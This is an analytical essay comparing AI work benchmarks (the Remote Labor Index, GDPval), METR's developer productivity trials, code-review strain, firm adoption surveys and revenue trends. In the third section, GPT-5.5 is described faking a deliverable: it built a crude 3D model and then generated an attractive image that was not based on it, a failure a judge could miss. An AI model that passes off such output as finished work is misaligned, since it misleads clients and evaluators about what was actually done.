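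At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, a rate of 2.5%. GPT-5 completed four. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has since completed 38, or 15.8%, compared with 20 for Opus 4.8 and 15 for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates Fable 5's result to July 2026. Both Clark and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give the rate as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Fable 5's improvement over the 2025 agents is too large to be luck, although luck could easily explain the five-project difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

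Some of the rise may come from a better set-up. In the first tests, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. The newer agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised their work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the others', because it costs more to run. The Center changed the set-up and the models together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The set-up probably isn't the main cause, though, because Opus 4.5 reached only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to it.

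The Center also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent to match the human results for four earlier models, then used it on two newer ones. The agent gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a pass rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly. A judge can miss a failure by not opening all the files. In one project, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't made from that model.

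### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Someone who saw only one of these figures would get a very different idea of what it can do at work. Brand and Burnham compared both tests with a third, APEX-Agents, which the company Mercor built from work in banking, consulting and law:

| | APEX-Agents | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
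| Average time for a person | 2 hours | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical work | Financial models, legal analysis | Research and writing | Design, video, audio, 3D models |
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them and made them hard for models | Experts wrote them | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Information supplied | Relevant files mixed with irrelevant ones | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs |
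| Standard | A list of facts, checked by a model | As good as a professional's work | As good as a professional's work and acceptable to a client |
| Best score, February 2026 | 30% | 74% | 4% |

Task length explains little of the gap. Win rates on GDPval do fall as tasks get longer, but APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and a much lower score than GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish some work in minutes that takes people hours, such as digital art, but they still can't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music.

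Missing context doesn't explain the difference in scores either, because both tests supply the context the model needs. Models may score lower on APEX-Agents partly because its files are untidy, though its designers also made the tasks hard on purpose. Missing context matters more for the gap between all these tests and an ordinary job.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use different standards, but this can't explain most of the gap between their results. A GDPval grader can prefer a model's report because it is clearer, even if a client would have sent both reports back. On the Remote Labor Index, one missing file can make a project fail. If GDPval instead counted every answer that experts considered at least acceptable, GPT-5's score would rise from 39% to about 82%, which is even further from its 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

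GDPval and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) test different kinds of work, which best explains why their results differ. RLI reports that early agents failed mostly because their work looked amateurish (45.6% of failures) or was incomplete (35.7%), and sometimes because it was inconsistent, as when a house changed shape from one picture to the next. Their few successes included writing reports and finding data, which is close to what GDPval tests. RLI also depends heavily on vision and on using graphical software, both of which are weaknesses of many models. GDPval is therefore more relevant to a company that needs market research, and RLI to one that needs product animations.

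Both tests show improvement. GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5 by 46 points on GDPval and by 11 projects on the Remote Labor Index. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) also found broad, gradual improvement, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few kinds of work. For the study, experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's answers to more than 6,000 job tasks. A language model could attempt all of these tasks in text, so the study can't show whether AI is improving at the same rate in design or video work.

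### METR's experiments with developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to find out what happens when people use AI in their own jobs, which none of these tests shows. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

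Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The trial is strong evidence about the developers who took part, because it randomly assigned which tasks they did with AI. It doesn't show that AI slows down most programmers. These developers knew their projects very well, so the models could add little to their knowledge. The sample was also small, and the margin of error for the extra time taken ran from 2% to 39%. The tools are now well out of date.

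METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with a range of 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

METR itself considers these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

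In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks. Seven take 5 hours each with or without AI, and the other three take 20 hours each by hand but 2 hours each with AI. Using AI would cut the total from 95 hours to 41, a saving of 57%. If the developer keeps the three long tasks out of the trial, the trial will find no saving.

METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its figures suggest, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say by how much. It cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once while working on something else, so they could no longer say how long one task had taken.

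The two trials are therefore weak evidence about how much the models improved over the year. The gap between what developers believed and what happened in the first trial is more useful, because much of the other evidence about AI at work comes from asking people how it affected them.

### More code than reviewers can read

Records of finished work don't depend on anyone's memory. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. They counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that coworkers normally check before accepting. Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level, and total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. AI eventually wrote about 90% of all pull requests.

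The number of people reviewing the changes grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company coped partly by having people review a smaller share of the pull requests. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number without a human review rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

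The company accepted AI-written changes as often as other changes, which suggests that they weren't much worse. But it had also begun to approve some changes automatically, so acceptance is now a somewhat weaker sign of quality. When people did review AI-written changes, they left about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to finish. In METR's study of SWE-bench solutions, maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests, so less human review could let real faults through.

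The study covers one company, which had set output as a target. Developers with such a target may propose changes they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A count of pull requests also doesn't show whether customers got a better product.

In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match.

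Making a release also involves deciding what to build, testing it, documenting it and getting people to agree. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which is what a rise of 180% implies. If everything else takes as long as before, releases will rise by 30%. The 36% is invented, but the example shows that both findings could be right without any of the extra code being useless. Some of the extra activity may also have been worth little, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Slow testing is a weaker explanation for the lack of extra downloads, but the number of people who need a program may not have grown.

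AI has probably contributed more to programming than to any other work, and software development leaves unusually good records. Researchers would have much less to count in a similar study of lawyers or designers.

### Profits and adoption

Benefits in one team might still be too small to show up in a firm's accounts. McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on operating profit. That share had changed little from a year earlier, even though the share of firms expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% among those with revenue above $1 billion.

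This is weak evidence that AI isn't useful. The answers come from managers, who may be as wrong about AI's effect as METR's developers were. A yes-or-no question also misses further gains at firms that had already benefited. And a tool can be useful without raising profits. If AI halves every translation agency's costs and competition forces them to halve their prices, customers benefit but the agencies earn no more than before.

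Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI, beyond what they paid for it. Estimates like this are also uncertain, because they usually rest on what people say they would want in return for giving something up. But they measure the benefit to customers, which a survey of profits leaves out.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. US Census Bureau survey figures published in August 2026 show that the share of businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Neither figure measures how much work AI does. The Census survey counts a firm that uses AI for one small job the same as one that uses it everywhere, and most firms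 are small.

### Revenue as evidence of usefulness

AI developers' revenue is the best evidence that rising scores reflect something useful, because customers pay with their own money and most can stop when they like. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. That month the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

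Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has recently grown by about 14 or 15 points a year. Revenue that grew tenfold a year for any reason would therefore fit the relationship almost equally well. The next table shows two invented cases over four quarters. In both, the index rises by 15 points over the year and revenue grows tenfold.

| Quarter | Rise in the index | Revenue growth if it follows the index | Revenue growth if it only follows its own trend |
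|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 36% | 78% |
| 2 | 6 points | 151% | 78% |
| 3 | 2 points | 36% | 78% |
| 4 | 5 points | 115% | 78% |

An analyst who looks only at the start and end of the year can't tell the two cases apart. The difference shows only when progress speeds up or slows down, and even then customers may take months to react to a better model.

The tenfold rule could also be tested by comparing companies at one point in time. If it held there too, a developer with a 5-point lead should earn a little more than twice as much as its rival. OpenAI's history doesn't fit the rule closely. The best Epoch score rose from about 142 in December 2024 to 167 in September 2026, so under the rule revenue should have grown about 46 times. OpenAI's grew about twelvefold, even if Axios, citing unnamed sources, was right that it was close to $70 billion. Anthropic took a growing share of the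 market in this period, so OpenAI's revenue alone isn't a fair test of the whole industry. But sales clearly depend on prices, marketing and what competitors offer, as well as on the best available score.

Higher revenue may also partly cause higher benchmark scores, because revenue pays for chips and more computing power raises scores. Investment can raise both scores and revenue, because it pays for chips as well as the free trials and larger sales teams that attract customers.

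The relationship between benchmark scores and revenue is still unlikely to be a coincidence. A model that can finish an hour of programming is worth more to a software company than one that can complete a line of code, and benchmarks measure part of that difference. Revenue this large would be hard to explain if higher scores had brought customers no benefit. But the relationship can't show how much more useful another 15 points will make a model, or in which jobs. Revenue could grow tenfold because models do ten times as much programming work, even if they do hardly any more accounting.

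### Missing ability and slow adoption

Low use of AI in firms can mean that models can't do the work, or that firms haven't yet arranged to use what models can do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress the second possibility in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Each takes time, and adoption can move only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors at first because owners had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work, which took decades.

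Patel takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks large companies have failed to transform themselves with AI because it is hard to get ordinary human work out of current models, not because their managers are too cautious. The main difficulty, in his view, is that the models don't learn on the job. Firms would need to reorganise much less for a system that learned as an employee does, since they already know how to take on new employees.

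Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that models lack some abilities, and they point out that a high bar exam score shows very little about whether a model can practise law. But the two explanations lead to different expectations. If missing abilities limit the gains from AI, a firm that has fully adopted it should gain little until a better model arrives. If the limit is adoption, gains should keep growing for years even if models stop improving, and firms that reorganise early should do much better than others with the same model.

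The Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring ability alone. The agent has the brief, the files and the software, and no manager or old computer system holds it back, yet even Fable 5 fails on 84% of the projects. Slow adoption can't explain those failures. It better explains the gap between ability and use for the kind of work in GDPval, where GPT-5.5 does as well as a professional or better on most tasks, while about four in five US businesses told the Census Bureau that they didn't use AI. But GDPval leaves out the unwritten knowledge and the conversations with colleagues that many of those jobs require, which weakens this argument.

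The company that He and colleagues studied is harder to classify. It had adopted AI almost completely, and the main limit became the time people needed to check the results. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the company had to learn a new way of reviewing code, as factory owners had to learn where to put their machines. Patel could answer that the company needed so much review only because it couldn't trust the model. Both would be partly right, because a more reliable model would need less checking and a better process would get more out of the same model.

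Firms can tell the two causes apart in their own work. Suppose the furniture maker's model processes few invoices. If it handles them correctly once someone gives it access to the accounts, the problem was adoption. If it has access and still keeps getting one supplier's delivery charges wrong, either it lacks an ability or nobody has written down the rule. Surveys like McKinsey's don't collect this kind of detail.

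### Whether an ability score predicts a work outcome

None of these studies links a score for a specific ability, such as memory or reasoning, to a result at work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index scored finished tasks, the METR trials measured how long tasks took, and the studies of firms didn't measure models' abilities. It is therefore still unknown whether an AI system's cognitive profile predicts how well it does paid work.

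The Center for AI Safety has come closest to having the data to test whether ability scores track performance on paid work. Dan Hendrycks worked on both the AGI Score and the Remote Labor Index, and GPT-5 scored 57% on the first and 1.7% on the second. But results from one model can't show whether the two measures are related. Mazeika and colleagues also stress that the Remote Labor Index covers the skills of many different specialists, not those of one well-educated person.

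Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scoring more models would be of limited help in finding which abilities matter for completing projects. If a model with a better memory also completes more projects, the reason could be its memory, its vision or its reasoning. Separating these explanations would require a large sample of models with uneven strengths.

Changing one thing about a single model is more promising. Patwardhan and colleagues came close to this when they told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and check them before submitting them. GPT-5 then checked its work in 97% of cases, up from 15%. Serious formatting errors in its slides fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by about 5 percentage points. GPT-5 could already detect such errors but seldom checked for them. However, the instructions also changed several other things, and nobody had separately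 scored how well GPT-5 checked its work, so the experiment doesn't show that such a score would have predicted the gain.

A test of memory could use the same approach. A company could give one model the same month of invoices twice, once with its stored notes and once without, and count the corrections employees had to make each time. Repeating this with systems that have different memory scores would show whether a higher score means fewer corrections.
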